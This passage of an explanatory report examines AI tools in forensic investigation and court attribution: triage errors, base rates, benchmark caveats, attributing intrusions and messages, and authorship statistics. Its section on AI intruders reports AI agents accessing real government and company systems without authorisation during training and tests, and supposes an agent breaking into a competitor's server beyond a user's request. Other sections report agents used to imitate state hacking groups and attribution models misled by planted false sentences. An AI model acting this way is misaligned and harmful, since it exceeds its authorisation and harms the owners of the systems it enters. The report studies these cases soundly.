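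Nobody tested whether GPT-4 could work out from this material that Heisenberg had stolen cars. In the payroll case, the agent could copy all forty log lines correctly, score 100 percent for extraction accuracy, and still name the wrong woman.

### How the tools go wrong

Jajodia and colleagues saw weaker models invent answers or simulate an investigation without any evidence. Murtuza (2025), working on *Scout*, a prototype that ranks seized files for an investigator, found that smaller models were often wrong about network traffic and added details that were not in it. Invented details are the easiest errors to catch because a person who checks the original data will not find them there.

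Errors are harder to catch when a model misreads something real. Anand and colleagues examined 19 harmless events that at least four of their five models had reported as attacks. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One was a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which several models took as a sign that someone was hiding their activity, though an administrator who wanted to save disk space might well choose the same name.

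Asking a second model would help with most such errors, since 350 of the false positives came from only one or two models, but it wouldn't have helped much with these 19.

Investigators can also misread a time if its zone is missing. One database entry from the phone in Khatiwala and colleagues' study is 1617477858090, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. That is 19:24:18 on April 3, 2021 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard that many servers use, and 15:24:18 on the US east coast. The study prints the east coast time once with its zone and once without. An investigator who took the unlabeled time for UTC would place the event four hours too early, perhaps before the suspect had reached the building. A tool can also attach the right time to the wrong event. GPT-4 assigned one timestamp from the phone to Twitter because the data lacked the details needed to show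 where it belonged.

Answers can also change with the wording of the question. Sleeba C and Nath (2026) tested this in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, a survey of AI tools for police officers who arrive first at a cybercrime. They asked the AI model DeepSeek, in five different wordings, whether to turn off a computer that may be infected with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. It advised turning the computer off three times and advised against it twice. The forensic advice is to leave it on at first, because its memory may hold the key that unlocks the files. Five answers from one model are too few to give an error rate, but an officer would normally ask only once and could get the wrong answer.

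Anand and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. They wrote a second, more detailed prompt for each task and scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. GPT-5 mini's score for finding stolen data rose from 0.12 to 0.62. The scores with the new prompts are probably a little high, because the researchers wrote those prompts after studying false alarms in some of the test scenarios. Log format also mattered. The researchers gave the models some scenarios as both a raw log and a condensed version. The models made 75 false accusations in total, and only one appeared in both formats.

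### Why most flagged alerts can be false

A detection rate of 97.1 percent sounds as if a flagged alert is almost certainly real. Whether it is depends on how many of the alerts were real to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose a company's security software raises 10,000 alerts and 2 percent of them are real. At the rates Begimher and colleagues report, the agent would pass on:

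```
real alerts:    200 × 0.971  =   194
false alerts: 9,800 × 0.266  = 2,607

share of passed alerts that are real: 194 / (194 + 2,607) = 7%
```

About 93 of every 100 alerts that the agent classifies as real would be false. In the benchmark, 60 percent of the cases were real attacks, so about 84 percent of the alerts it classified as real were real attacks. Both calculations use the same error rates for the agent and differ only in the mix of cases.

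The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.971 / 0.266, or about 3.7. A flag therefore makes an attack somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence if attacks are rare. Human analysts have the same problem. If an analyst performed in the middle of the human ranges, about 7 percent of the alerts they passed on would also be real.

The agent would still be useful, because the company's analysts could skip the 7,199 alerts it dismissed, 72 percent of the total, and miss only about six real ones. But presenting one of its flags to a jury as a finding would be a problem.

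A better model reduces the problem, but a small test can't show by how much. GPT-5 dismissed all 80 false alerts in the Canadian test. If its true rate of false alarms were 3.7 percent, it would still dismiss all 80 about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, it would pass on about 360 false alerts from the company's 9,800, along with about 190 real ones, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

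### From a benchmark to a case

A known error rate is one of the *Daubert* factors, so a lawyer who wants an agent's findings admitted may quote a benchmark. The judge should ask what the benchmark counted. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, the models had to find the moments when an intruder moved from one computer to another. GPT-5 reported four of the 61,121 log lines as moves. Three of the four were wrong, and it missed 18 of the 19 real moves. An expert could still truthfully testify that its false positive rate was about one in 20,000.

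People who build these tests also weigh errors differently from a court. Begimher and colleagues combine their two rates into one score that counts missed attacks nine times as heavily as false alarms. They reason that a missed attack leaves the intruder inside, while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. Their agent scores 0.94 out of 1 this way, but would score about 0.75 if false alarms counted nine times as heavily as missed attacks. Criminal courts are closer to the second weighting, since a false alarm there can mean convicting an innocent person. A vendor that tunes its agent for the first score may make it more prone to false alarms.

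The four tests scored agents on determining whether an attack had happened and what it had done, not on identifying who was using an account. Naming the group behind an intrusion and identifying the author of a message are separate tasks with their own tests. The former employee's lawyer could accept every number in these benchmarks and still point out that nobody has measured how accurately an agent identifies the person using an account, which is what matters to her.

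An average also hides how much results vary between cases. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 91 percent of the detection points on one of the hacked computers and 60 percent on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about one difficult network incident but only a third of the questions about a difficult memory incident. If the case in court resembles the memory incident, the average of 81.7 percent is misleading, but a single incident is too little evidence to give a better figure.

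Even an error rate from the right kind of case describes only a group of investigations, so someone has to examine the evidence the agent used to find out whether a particular result is wrong. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 studies, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that success on the final task does not show whether an agent used the evidence faithfully. Sleeba C and Nath add that most existing tests pay little attention to whether a tool's steps could be reproduced and presented in court.

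### Evidence that would help the accused

Triage errors affect the two sides unequally because the investigator reads what the payroll agent flags, but probably nobody reads what it passes over. Human review therefore catches some of the items wrongly flagged against the former employee, but not the evidence in her favour that the agent missed.

The weakness that Wang and colleagues found could matter a great deal to her. If an intruder had planted a program on her laptop that let him use her account remotely, that program would be a persistence mechanism, the category in which agents did worst. An agent that followed the alerts would find that her account had opened the payroll folder but might miss the program that explained it.

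An agent can also hide evidence that helps a suspect while making no error by the standards of these tests. Suppose someone at an office computer copied files at 2:14 a.m. The building's records show that the suspect's door card was used to leave at six, and her phone was connected to her home network during the copying. An agent looking for attacks would be right to dismiss both records as ordinary activity, and it would get full marks on a benchmark, even though the records are her alibi.

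Giving the agent more background may make this worse. Murtuza found that his models often did better when given more information about the investigation, but in a real case that information usually comes from investigators who already have a suspect. A model given the theory that the former employee took the records will probably rank files about her above files about the contractor. Scout leaves the final judgment to the investigator, but one who finds what he needs in the first hundred files has little reason to read further down the list. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, but they may not recognise it if nobody has read it.

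Reading a random sample of what the agent dismissed can easily miss rare errors. In the example with 10,000 alerts, about six of the 7,199 dismissed alerts were real. An examiner who read 500 of the dismissed alerts at random would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the six. A single login that helped the defence would be far harder to find by chance in two million log lines. The defence expert would do better to search for specific signs that somebody else used the account, such as two sessions open at once, a login from an unfamiliar device, or a password reset that the former employee did not request.

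## Can an intrusion be attributed to a person, group or state?

Attribution is the claim that a particular person, group, state or AI model was the source of an act or a message. In the payroll case, the AI agent attributed the copying to a former employee, although the server's log contains only addresses, accounts, times and file names. An investigator can sometimes use such a log to identify the culprit, but she has to prove several separate facts to do so, and strong evidence for one may not help prove another.

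### From an address to a government

| Link | Usual evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Internet address or device name in the log | Shared connection, rented server, a stranger's hacked computer |
| Account | Login record, password, code sent to a phone | Stolen or shared password, session left open, software acting for the owner |
| Person at the keyboard | Door records, private activity on the same device, files found there, messages | Someone else at the desk, remote control of the device, planted files |
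| Group | Tools, servers and habits seen in earlier intrusions | Tools that others bought, copied or leaked; imitation |
| State | Choice of targets, working hours, orders, salaries | Criminals with similar interests, contractors working for someone else, another state's deception |

Mobile operators routinely put large numbers of customers behind one internet address. To tell them apart, the operator needs the exact time and the port number, which separates one connection from another. If the victim's server clock was an hour slow, the operator may identify the wrong customer to the police. Intruders also tend to connect through rented servers or through the computers of people who don't know anyone else is using them.

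American judges have recognised that an internet address does not necessarily identify the person using it. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film's owner sued the operator of an adult care home because someone had shared the film over his internet connection, which residents and visitors could also use. The Ninth Circuit held that the lawsuit could not go ahead merely because he was the subscriber.

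Prosecutors need to identify a person to convict, so tracing an intrusion to a server or a habit is not enough. A foreign ministry often doesn't need to identify a person, because it mainly wants to know which government to blame. Security analysts have therefore become used to attributing intrusions to a group and a state from evidence about the machine, without learning who typed the commands.

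### The link the payroll agent skipped

The agent attributed the account's activity to the former employee because the staff list assigned the account to her. That list shows only who was supposed to use the account, so the agent did not establish who was actually using it.

The attribution may also have been made without identifying the machine. If the log records each login's source address, and that address is the company's gateway for remote staff, everyone who works from home would appear under the same address, so it could not be used to identify any one of them.

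To fill these gaps, the company would need evidence from outside the log. The gateway may have its own records, which may trace the connection to the former employee's home. That would make it much less likely that one of the colleagues who knew her password was responsible, although a visitor or someone in control of her laptop could still have done it. Evidence of her private activity at the same time would be stronger. If someone used her laptop to pay her electricity bill at 2:10 a.m. and the copying began from the same laptop at 2:14, an impostor would have had to sit at her computer and pay her bill before starting to copy.

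She may also have let an AI assistant act through her account, for example to collect documents. The log would look the same whether she opened the payroll folder or the assistant opened it without being asked. The assistant's history of instructions could show which happened, but an investigator who doesn't know she used an assistant won't request it.

An AI agent could be useful for checking all this, because it can compare gateway records, phone codes and laptop activity far faster than a person. But it can only compare what someone gives it, and in this case the investigator gave it a log and a staff list.

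### How analysts recognise a group

Security companies rarely know the names of the people who broke into a client's network. They compare the intrusion with earlier ones and sort similar intrusions into clusters. A name such as Fancy Bear is a label for one of these clusters, so an analyst who says "Fancy Bear did it" means that whoever broke in probably also carried out the other intrusions in that cluster. The analyst needs further evidence to show that those people work for Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

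Analysts rely heavily on intruders' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), such as how they usually get in, how they move between computers and what they look for. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues TTPs in a public database called ATT&CK. Intruders can change a server address in minutes, but changing how they work means retraining people, so TTPs ought to stay useful as clues for longer.

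Most intruders' habits are common. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) counted the groups in public databases that had at least one technique specific to that group. Based on the databases alone, 52 groups did, or 6.4 percent. Adding techniques that analysts had listed in their published reports raised this to 119 groups, or 14.7 percent. For the other groups, a match would have to rest on a combination of habits, which is harder to judge because nobody knows how many unrelated intruders would show the same one.

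Code shared with a group's known tools can help attribute an intrusion, but it is good evidence only if outsiders could not have obtained it. In 2017 researchers linked the WannaCry ransomware to North Korea partly because an early version shared code with tools of the Lazarus Group, which other analysts had already tied to that country. WannaCry also spread using a leaked attack program developed by the US National Security Agency, but this was not good evidence that the agency wrote WannaCry, because others could obtain the program.

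Infrastructure means the servers and website names that intruders use. Groups reuse them to save money or out of carelessness, so a server that turns up in two intrusions can connect them. It can also mislead, because hosting companies rent the same server to one customer after another, and intruders sometimes take over each other's servers. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group widely thought to be Russian, had taken over an Iranian group's servers and used them for its own spying.

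Security companies each sort intrusions into groups using their own clients' data, and they disagree on both the groups and their names. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, found 3,287 group names in 13,371 reports and 17 company naming systems. They doubt that the industry can adopt one standard, because companies would have to share sensitive data from clients' networks. An expert witness who names a group should therefore say whose definition she is using.

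The companies also have different data. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of paid feeds from two leading companies, which found that the feeds overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0 percent on the groups they tracked. When a prosecutor points out that two companies reached the same conclusion, their agreement is corroboration if each worked from its own data. But if one had little data and took the name from the other's report, the jury is hearing one opinion twice. The defence should ask each company what it observed itself.

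Attributions can also change for years. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces the reports of Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike on WhisperGate, malware that attacked Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. The attribution eventually settled on GRU Unit 29155, which the United States and its allies publicly named in September 2024. A trial in the first months after the attack would have had to rely on a much less settled account.

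### What "high confidence" means

Governments and security companies often announce an attribution "with high confidence". US intelligence agencies use this phrase to describe the quality and consistency of their information, and they warn in published assessments that a high-confidence judgment may still be wrong. They state likelihood separately, using terms defined in Intelligence Community Directive 203, where "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent. Private companies borrow this vocabulary, often without defining it.

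Even at the top of that range, one judgment in twenty would be wrong. Criminal jurors have to be firmly convinced of guilt, and it is hard to see how they could be if they thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the defendant was innocent. The comparison also understates the problem, because the assessment is usually about a group or a government rather than a person. An agency could be certain that a GRU unit broke into a network and still not know which of the unit's officers did it.

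Intelligence analysts can use intercepted calls, informants and the work of foreign agencies. Prosecutors often can't use any of this, because doing so would endanger the source or because nobody with first-hand knowledge can testify. If a prosecutor calls a private analyst instead, the judge has to apply Rule 702 to the analyst's testimony. The analyst would probably struggle to give an error rate, since intruders seldom confirm or deny an attribution.

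A criminal charge requires much less proof than a conviction. In July 2018 a US grand jury indicted twelve GRU officers for hacking the Democratic Party and others. The indictment is detailed and probably accurate, but no trial jury has heard the evidence against the officers. A jury in a different case heard evidence about one of them, Ivan Ermakov.

### Two attributions that went to trial

By the time of *United States v. Klyushin*, Ermakov was working for M-13, Vladislav Klyushin's technology company in Moscow. Intruders broke into two American firms that file financial reports for public companies. They read earnings reports before publication, and a group of traders used the information to make about $90 million. Swiss police arrested Klyushin in 2021, and a Boston jury convicted him in February 2023.

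The intruders had logged in with employees' stolen passwords and hidden behind servers in several countries. One of the prosecution's links to Ermakov came from app updates on his phone. His Apple account had received them at an internet address that someone used minutes later to log in to one of the filing firms. Others could have used that address too, so the evidence was strong mainly because the two events were so close together in time.

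The prosecutors did not claim that Klyushin had broken in himself. They tied him to the scheme through brokerage accounts, profits and messages with Ermakov. An expert also put the odds of the traders picking so many clients of those two firms by chance at less than one in a trillion. That figure rules out luck but not other explanations, such as an employee who sold the reports. The prosecutors needed the logins, messages and accounts to address those.

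In *United States v. Schulte*, by contrast, there were many possible suspects inside one building. WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's secret hacking tools in March 2017, and prosecutors accused Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build them. In April 2016 his colleagues had taken away some of his access rights. Prosecutors said that four days later he used access he had kept to restore the system to a state saved before the change, copied a backup, undid the restoration and deleted logs. The files on WikiLeaks matched a backup from March 3, 2016, and records showed that someone had opened that backup during this period.

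Investigators recovered traces of the commands from his work computer, which linked the theft to a machine and an account. His behaviour at home linked it more closely to him. He had downloaded software of the kind that WikiLeaks recommended to its sources, researched how to erase disks, and then erased his own. The defence argued that the network was badly secured and that many other people could have taken the files. In 2020 the jury convicted him of contempt and lying to investigators but could not agree about the leak. A second jury convicted him of the leak in 2022.

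In both cases, prosecutors identified a particular account or address at a particular minute, then presented evidence from the suspects' private lives that an impostor would have struggled to produce. Neither case depended on an analyst's opinion that the intrusion looked like the work of a known group. Even so, prosecutors needed a second trial to convict Schulte of the leak.

### How well AI systems name a group or a nation

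*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) tests whether AI models can take over the comparison. It describes a system that looks up similar cases in 2,199 published threat reports, then asks a language model to name the likely culprit and give reasons. In a test on 30 more recent reports, GPT-4o named the right group as its first choice in 63.33 percent of cases and the right nation in 86.67 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right nation in 83.33 percent.

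A test of 30 reports is too small to justify two decimal places. The 63.33 percent is 19 reports out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 78 percent. In identifying the nation, one model scored 26 out of 30, which gives a range of roughly 70 to 95 percent, and the other scored 25, which gives 66 to 93 percent. The test therefore cannot show which model is better at this.

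The scoring was also lenient. Each model had three tries at every report, and the researchers counted a success if any of the three was right. An investigator who asked once would do worse. If the tries were independent of each other, the success rate on a single try could be as low as 28 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.284)³ ≈ 0.633

The real figure is between 28 and 63 percent, probably towards the upper end, because a model that gets a report right once tends to get it right again.

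In some errors, the system named the wrong group but the right nation, which helps explain why the nation scores are higher. It attributed an APT28 intrusion to APT29 (both Russian) and a Lazarus Group intrusion to Kimsuky (both North Korean). The nation answer is still not independent evidence of state involvement, because the model mostly takes the link between group and nation from the reports it has processed.

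Rani and Shukla also had GPT-4o grade the written reasons for fluency, clarity, coherence and informativeness, and the average scores ranged from 7.0 to 8.9 out of 10. These scores don't measure whether the reasons are true, and a jury would probably be more impressed by a wrong attribution in clear prose than by a correct one that was badly written.

Newer models do better on some tests. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, report that GPT-5 linked threats to the right group 89.2 percent of the time and to the right campaign 71.2 percent of the time. But the score depends a great deal on the test. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, compare results for the same models on two benchmarks of naming the attacker:

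| Model | CTI-Bench, exact answers only | CTI-Bench, related groups also count | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |

A vendor and its opponent could truthfully describe the same system, built on Sonnet 4.6, as 94 percent and 47 percent accurate respectively, so a judge should ask for the individual cases. Giving credit for naming a "related" group is reasonable when an analyst wants ideas about where to look, but hard to defend when the question is who carried out the intrusion.

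A deeper problem is that tests like these take their correct answers from published reports, so they measure how often a model agrees with the security companies. If a company blamed the wrong group, a model scores a point for repeating the mistake. The models also receive a summary in which a human analyst has already picked out the important traces, whereas the payroll agent had two million raw log lines.

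This dependence on reports makes the systems easy to mislead. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, blaming the attack on an uninvolved organisation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false culprit in 73.3 percent of the reports and GLM-5.3-Flash in 95.6 percent. Both are cheap models, and Qian did not run this part of the test on a leading one. The models' stated confidence was about as high for planted falsehoods as for the truth, so it did not help identify the errors.

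Qian also found that the models rarely invented names. Instead, they listed groups as the attackers when a report had mentioned them only in passing, for instance as a comparison. An investigator can catch this error by reading the passage, but she would find it harder to notice a false sentence on a security blog that her attribution tool had found by searching the web.

### Planted clues

A false flag is a trace that someone plants to make an intrusion look like another group's work. The best-known example comes from Olympic Destroyer, a destructive program that disrupted the website, wireless networks and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony in February 2018.

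Different analysts soon found resemblances between Olympic Destroyer and North Korean, Chinese and Russian work. The evidence for North Korea looked strongest. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden block in the programs they build, recording which versions of the tools the programmer used. The block in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a program by the Lazarus Group. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then noticed that the block listed older tools than those used to build Olympic Destroyer. Someone had copied it from the Lazarus program.

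The forgery failed because it contradicted other facts about the same file. It also shows why a perfect match is suspect when the trace is easy to copy. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of a GRU unit with this and other attacks. None has stood trial.

Creating a false flag used to require people who knew the imitated group well. AI agents may be making it cheaper. A team led by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics tested this in June 2026. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, told agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five known groups, three of them units of Russian military or foreign intelligence, and set them loose on practice networks that other AI agents were defending. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a well-resourced group, usually one with state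 backing.)

The agents broke into the simulated company network in all ten runs and mostly failed to break into the simulated military network in ten others. In the runs where they got in, between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques they used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with access to such a model could now pass for a state's hackers.

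The 71 percent score comes from comparing lists of techniques, so it cannot show that the agent would fool an experienced analyst. It is the share of the agent's techniques that fit APT28, and many techniques fit a lot of groups. To judge whether 71 percent is a good imitation, an analyst would need to know how the same agent would score against the other profiles, or with no instructions to imitate anyone. The agents also used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in any profile. They did not use custom-built malware, targeted emails to gain access, encrypted communications or attempts to destroy evidence, which are some of the things analysts look for first.

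All the agents also began in the same way, whichever group they were supposed to imitate. In eight of the ten successful runs, they took the same unusual step, which was not in any group's profile. Balassone and colleagues partly attribute this to the agents' shared training and tools, and warn that one attacking model and one software framework may not represent others. If real intruders adopt similar agents, the agents' habits may reveal which AI product the intruders use but very little about who they are. That seems a more serious threat to attribution by TTPs than deliberate imitation, because it can happen without any intent to mislead.

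AI systems are not yet much help in detecting false flags either. Meng and colleagues tested 15 models on this task, using a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed fakes and false alarms. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.679. The errors included treating widely available tools as the mark of one group and trusting traces that intruders had deliberately reused.

An analyst can still defend an attribution against the suggestion of a false flag by asking how easily an outsider could have copied each trace. Anyone can copy a technique from a public database. A private encryption key is very hard to copy, and so is a mistake that the intruder never knew he had made, such as Ermakov's phone updates.

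### When the intruder is an AI agent

On June 18, 2026, an AI model entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. No person had set out to attack the portal. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company named four affected agencies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

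The usual links are mostly missing in a case like this. The model used no private account or password that could be traced, and no person was typing the commands. Only the commands that reached a server remained, and the government learned whose they were because OpenAI told it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on newspaper articles, reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing its models' earlier work, and emailed a public inbox on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion.

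An admission like this is stronger evidence than any comparison of habits, because the company was admitting something embarrassing and held records that nobody else had. An investigator should still check it, since even an honest company might connect a test run to the wrong intrusion. If OpenAI's record of what the model sent matches the portal's log, command by command and at the same times, two independent records support the attribution.

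The victim's evidence may identify the kind of intruder but not who controlled it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion in July 2026. According to the security firm Clearwater (2026), Hugging Face described it as the work of an autonomous AI agent before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. An intruder's speed, persistence and style may well be enough to recognise it as an agent, and perhaps even to recognise the model behind it. But a popular model has many thousands of users, so recognising the model would not identify the user responsible.

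The developer therefore has much of the evidence, and others depend on its willingness to look and to report. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, and Clearwater reports that Anthropic found three models that had breached real organisations, apparently mistaking them for part of a simulated exercise. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters had published strong circumstantial evidence. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore advises an organisation that suspects an AI provider to notify the provider immediately and ask it for information. If the intruder runs a downloaded model on his own computer, there is no provider to ask.

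"Who is the source?" then becomes three questions, which may have different answers: which model chose the commands, who was running it and what they had asked it to do, and whether anyone meant the intrusion to happen. In the Australian case, OpenAI had built the model and was also running it, so it is reasonable to name the company in answer to the first two. The third matters because American computer crime law generally punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission, and an unintended result of a training run does not easily fit that description.

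Proving which agent broke in is less likely to settle who is responsible when a customer rents the model. Suppose a man tells an agent to "find out what our competitor charges", and it breaks into the competitor's server. The provider's log would prove that the agent did it on his account. His instructions are the best evidence of what he wanted. If he had written "get into their server", the agent would have been his tool for the break-in. His actual request is ambiguous, so the prosecution would want to know whether he saw what the agent was doing and let it continue.

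This also lets real intruders claim that an agent on their computer exceeded their instructions. That defence is easy to test if the full record of automated steps survives, but almost impossible if the intruder deleted it.

### Wording an expert could defend

An expert witness can avoid most of these problems by claiming only the link her evidence supports and naming the explanations she has not ruled out. She should be careful with the phrase "consistent with", which jurors are likely to hear as "matches". The payroll log is consistent with the former employee's guilt, but it is equally consistent with the guilt of anyone else who knew her password.

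| What she has | What she could say |
|---|---|
| The payroll log and the staff list | "The account assigned to the former employee opened these files at these times. The log does not show who was using it." |
| The same, plus private activity on her laptop | "The logins came from her laptop, and someone paid her electricity bill on it four minutes earlier. I searched for remote-control software and found none." |
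| Methods and a server seen before | "The methods and one server match intrusions that CrowdStrike calls Fancy Bear. Many groups use these methods, and another customer may have rented the server." |
| A group name from an AI system | "The system suggested three groups for me to compare. My opinion rests on the comparisons in my report." |
| Matching logs from a victim and an AI developer | "The commands that reached the server match the developer's record of one model's run. I found no instruction to enter that server." |

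The table has no row for a state because the computers an examiner studies seldom contain the evidence of orders and salaries that would prove a government's role. If the party that hired the examiner needs to prove that link, it should call a witness who knows about it first-hand.

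## Can a message be attributed to its author or to an AI model?

Suppose a week after someone copies the payroll records, the company gets an email from a new webmail account. The writer demands $50,000 and threatens to publish everyone's salary. The message is about 400 words long, and the sender connected through a rented server. Prosecutors think the former employee wrote it, but she denies it.

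Under Rule 901(b)(4), a party can authenticate a message through its contents, its distinctive features and the surrounding circumstances. Lawyers usually start with the account and the device, then look for details that few people besides the supposed author would have known. The judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find that the supposed author wrote the message.

In *United States v. Siddiqui* (2000), prosecutors accused Mohamed Siddiqui, a visiting professor in Alabama, of faking recommendations for a science award. They offered emails in which he had asked two colleagues to cover for him. The emails came from his university address, mentioned details he would have known, and used his nickname, "Mo". He had also phoned both colleagues soon afterwards with the same request. The Eleventh Circuit held that this was enough to authenticate the emails.

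In *Commonwealth v. Koch* (2011), police found text messages about drug sales on Amy Koch's phone. A detective conceded that he could not confirm she had written them, and that someone else had clearly written some of them. No sender or recipient testified, and nothing in the drug messages suggested that she had written them. A Pennsylvania appeals court ordered a new trial, and the state's supreme court later split evenly, which left that ruling in place.

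The payroll prosecutors have even less evidence, because they have no device. Their best evidence may be a line in the email about an unannounced pay freeze. That line is strong evidence if only the former employee and one manager knew about the freeze, but not if the whole payroll department did. So the prosecutors may ask an expert whether the email reads like the former employee's writing.

### How an expert compares writing

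Forensic linguists assume that each person has an idiolect, a fairly stable personal way of using language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) gives the Unabomber case as an example. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's earlier writings. None of the twelve is rare, but few people would use them all. The FBI used the comparison to get a search warrant, and agents found much better evidence in his cabin, including a live bomb.

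Newer methods leave the counting to software. LambdaG, which the Manchester linguist Andrea Nini developed with colleagues, works roughly like this:

1. The expert collects known texts, such as the former employee's work emails, and reference texts by many other people.
2. Software replaces words that depend on the topic with their part of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". What remains is mostly grammar.
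3. The software builds a statistical model of her grammar from the known texts, and thirty comparison models from random samples of the reference texts.
4. It goes through the disputed email and calculates how probable each word is, given up to nine words before it, under her model and under each comparison model.

Each word then gets a score:

```
score = average of log10 [ P(word | earlier words, her model)
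                         / P(word | earlier words, comparison model) ]
```

If her model gives "over" a 6 percent chance after "the N V", and the comparison models give it 3 percent, the word adds log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to the email's score. The score is the sum over all the email's words, and a positive total favours her as the author.

The total looks like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but it is usually far too large. The most extreme score in a set of newspaper articles was about 3,322, which would mean a ratio with more than 3,300 digits. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, attribute this to the method counting every use of a habit as new evidence, although someone who has used a phrase twice is quite likely to use it again.

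Experts normally fix this by calibration. They run the method on many pairs of texts whose authors they know, then fit a line that shrinks the scores to a realistic size:

log₁₀ LR = α + β × score

Calibration corrects an attribution method's results using pairs of texts whose authors are known, much like correcting a weather forecaster who says 70 percent on days when it rains 60 percent of the time. The pairs should resemble the texts in the case, but hardly anyone has a collection of, for example, extortion emails with known authors.

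In July 2026, Barlow and her co-authors proposed replacing the fitted line with a formula that needs only the disputed text:

log₁₀ LR = score × (words that occur once ÷ all words)

Suppose the extortion email scores 20, and 40 of its 400 words occur only once after the masking in step 2. The corrected score is 20 × 40/400 = 2, a likelihood ratio of 100. The researchers also tried a simpler correction, dividing the score by the square root of the text's length. That gives 20/20 = 1, a ratio of 10. With these invented numbers, a jury could hear a ratio of 100 or 10 for the same email, depending on which formula the expert used.

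### How well it works

Barlow and her co-authors tested the formulas on fifteen collections of English writing, using 8,380 pairs of texts. Half of the pairs had the same author. They measured performance with a cost that penalises each ratio according to how misleading it was:

```
same author:        log2(1 + 1/LR)
different authors:  log2(1 + LR)
```

A method that always answered 1 would have a cost of exactly 1 and tell the court nothing. A ratio of 100 costs about 0.01 when it points the right way and 6.7 when it points the wrong way, so a few confident mistakes can ruin the average. These are some of the results:

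| Type of writing | Cost with ordinary calibration | Cost with the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.313 |
| Emails from Enron | 0.518 | 0.479 |
| TripAdvisor reviews | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.808 | 0.856 |
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.777 |

The new formula beat ordinary calibration in about 45 percent of tests even though it needs no calibration data, and more than half of its losses were within 5 percent. But the type of writing mattered far more than the choice of formula. On academic papers, neither version did much better than always answering 1.

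Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove why the formula works and have tested it only on English. With the formula, an expert doesn't need texts like those in the case for calibration, but she still needs them to validate it for each case.

### What a ratio of 100 means

A likelihood ratio doesn't give the probability that someone wrote a message. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the odds that the other evidence had already established:

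odds after the comparison = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the expert reports a ratio of 100, and the jurors think every possible author was equally likely beforehand.

```
2 possible authors:       1/1     × 100 = 100 to 1      about 99%
10,000 possible authors:  1/9,999 × 100 = 1 to 100      about 1%
```

The expert's work is the same in both lines. A prosecutor who tells the jury that the former employee is "100 times more likely to be the author than not" has assumed the first line without saying so. If the email contains nothing that an outsider couldn't have found online, the second line may be closer to the truth. If it quotes twenty real salaries from the stolen file, far fewer people could have written it, and that evidence may help the prosecution more than the style comparison.

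Even a figure of 99 percent would only be the chance that she wrote the email. She could still be innocent of the copying charge, because somebody else could have copied the records and passed them to her.

*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an expert who states outright who wrote a text goes beyond her role. A federal judge in New Jersey had already set a comparable limit in *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), letting an FBI agent point out similarities between disputed writings and the defendant's known ones but not name the author.

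### Where the comparison goes wrong

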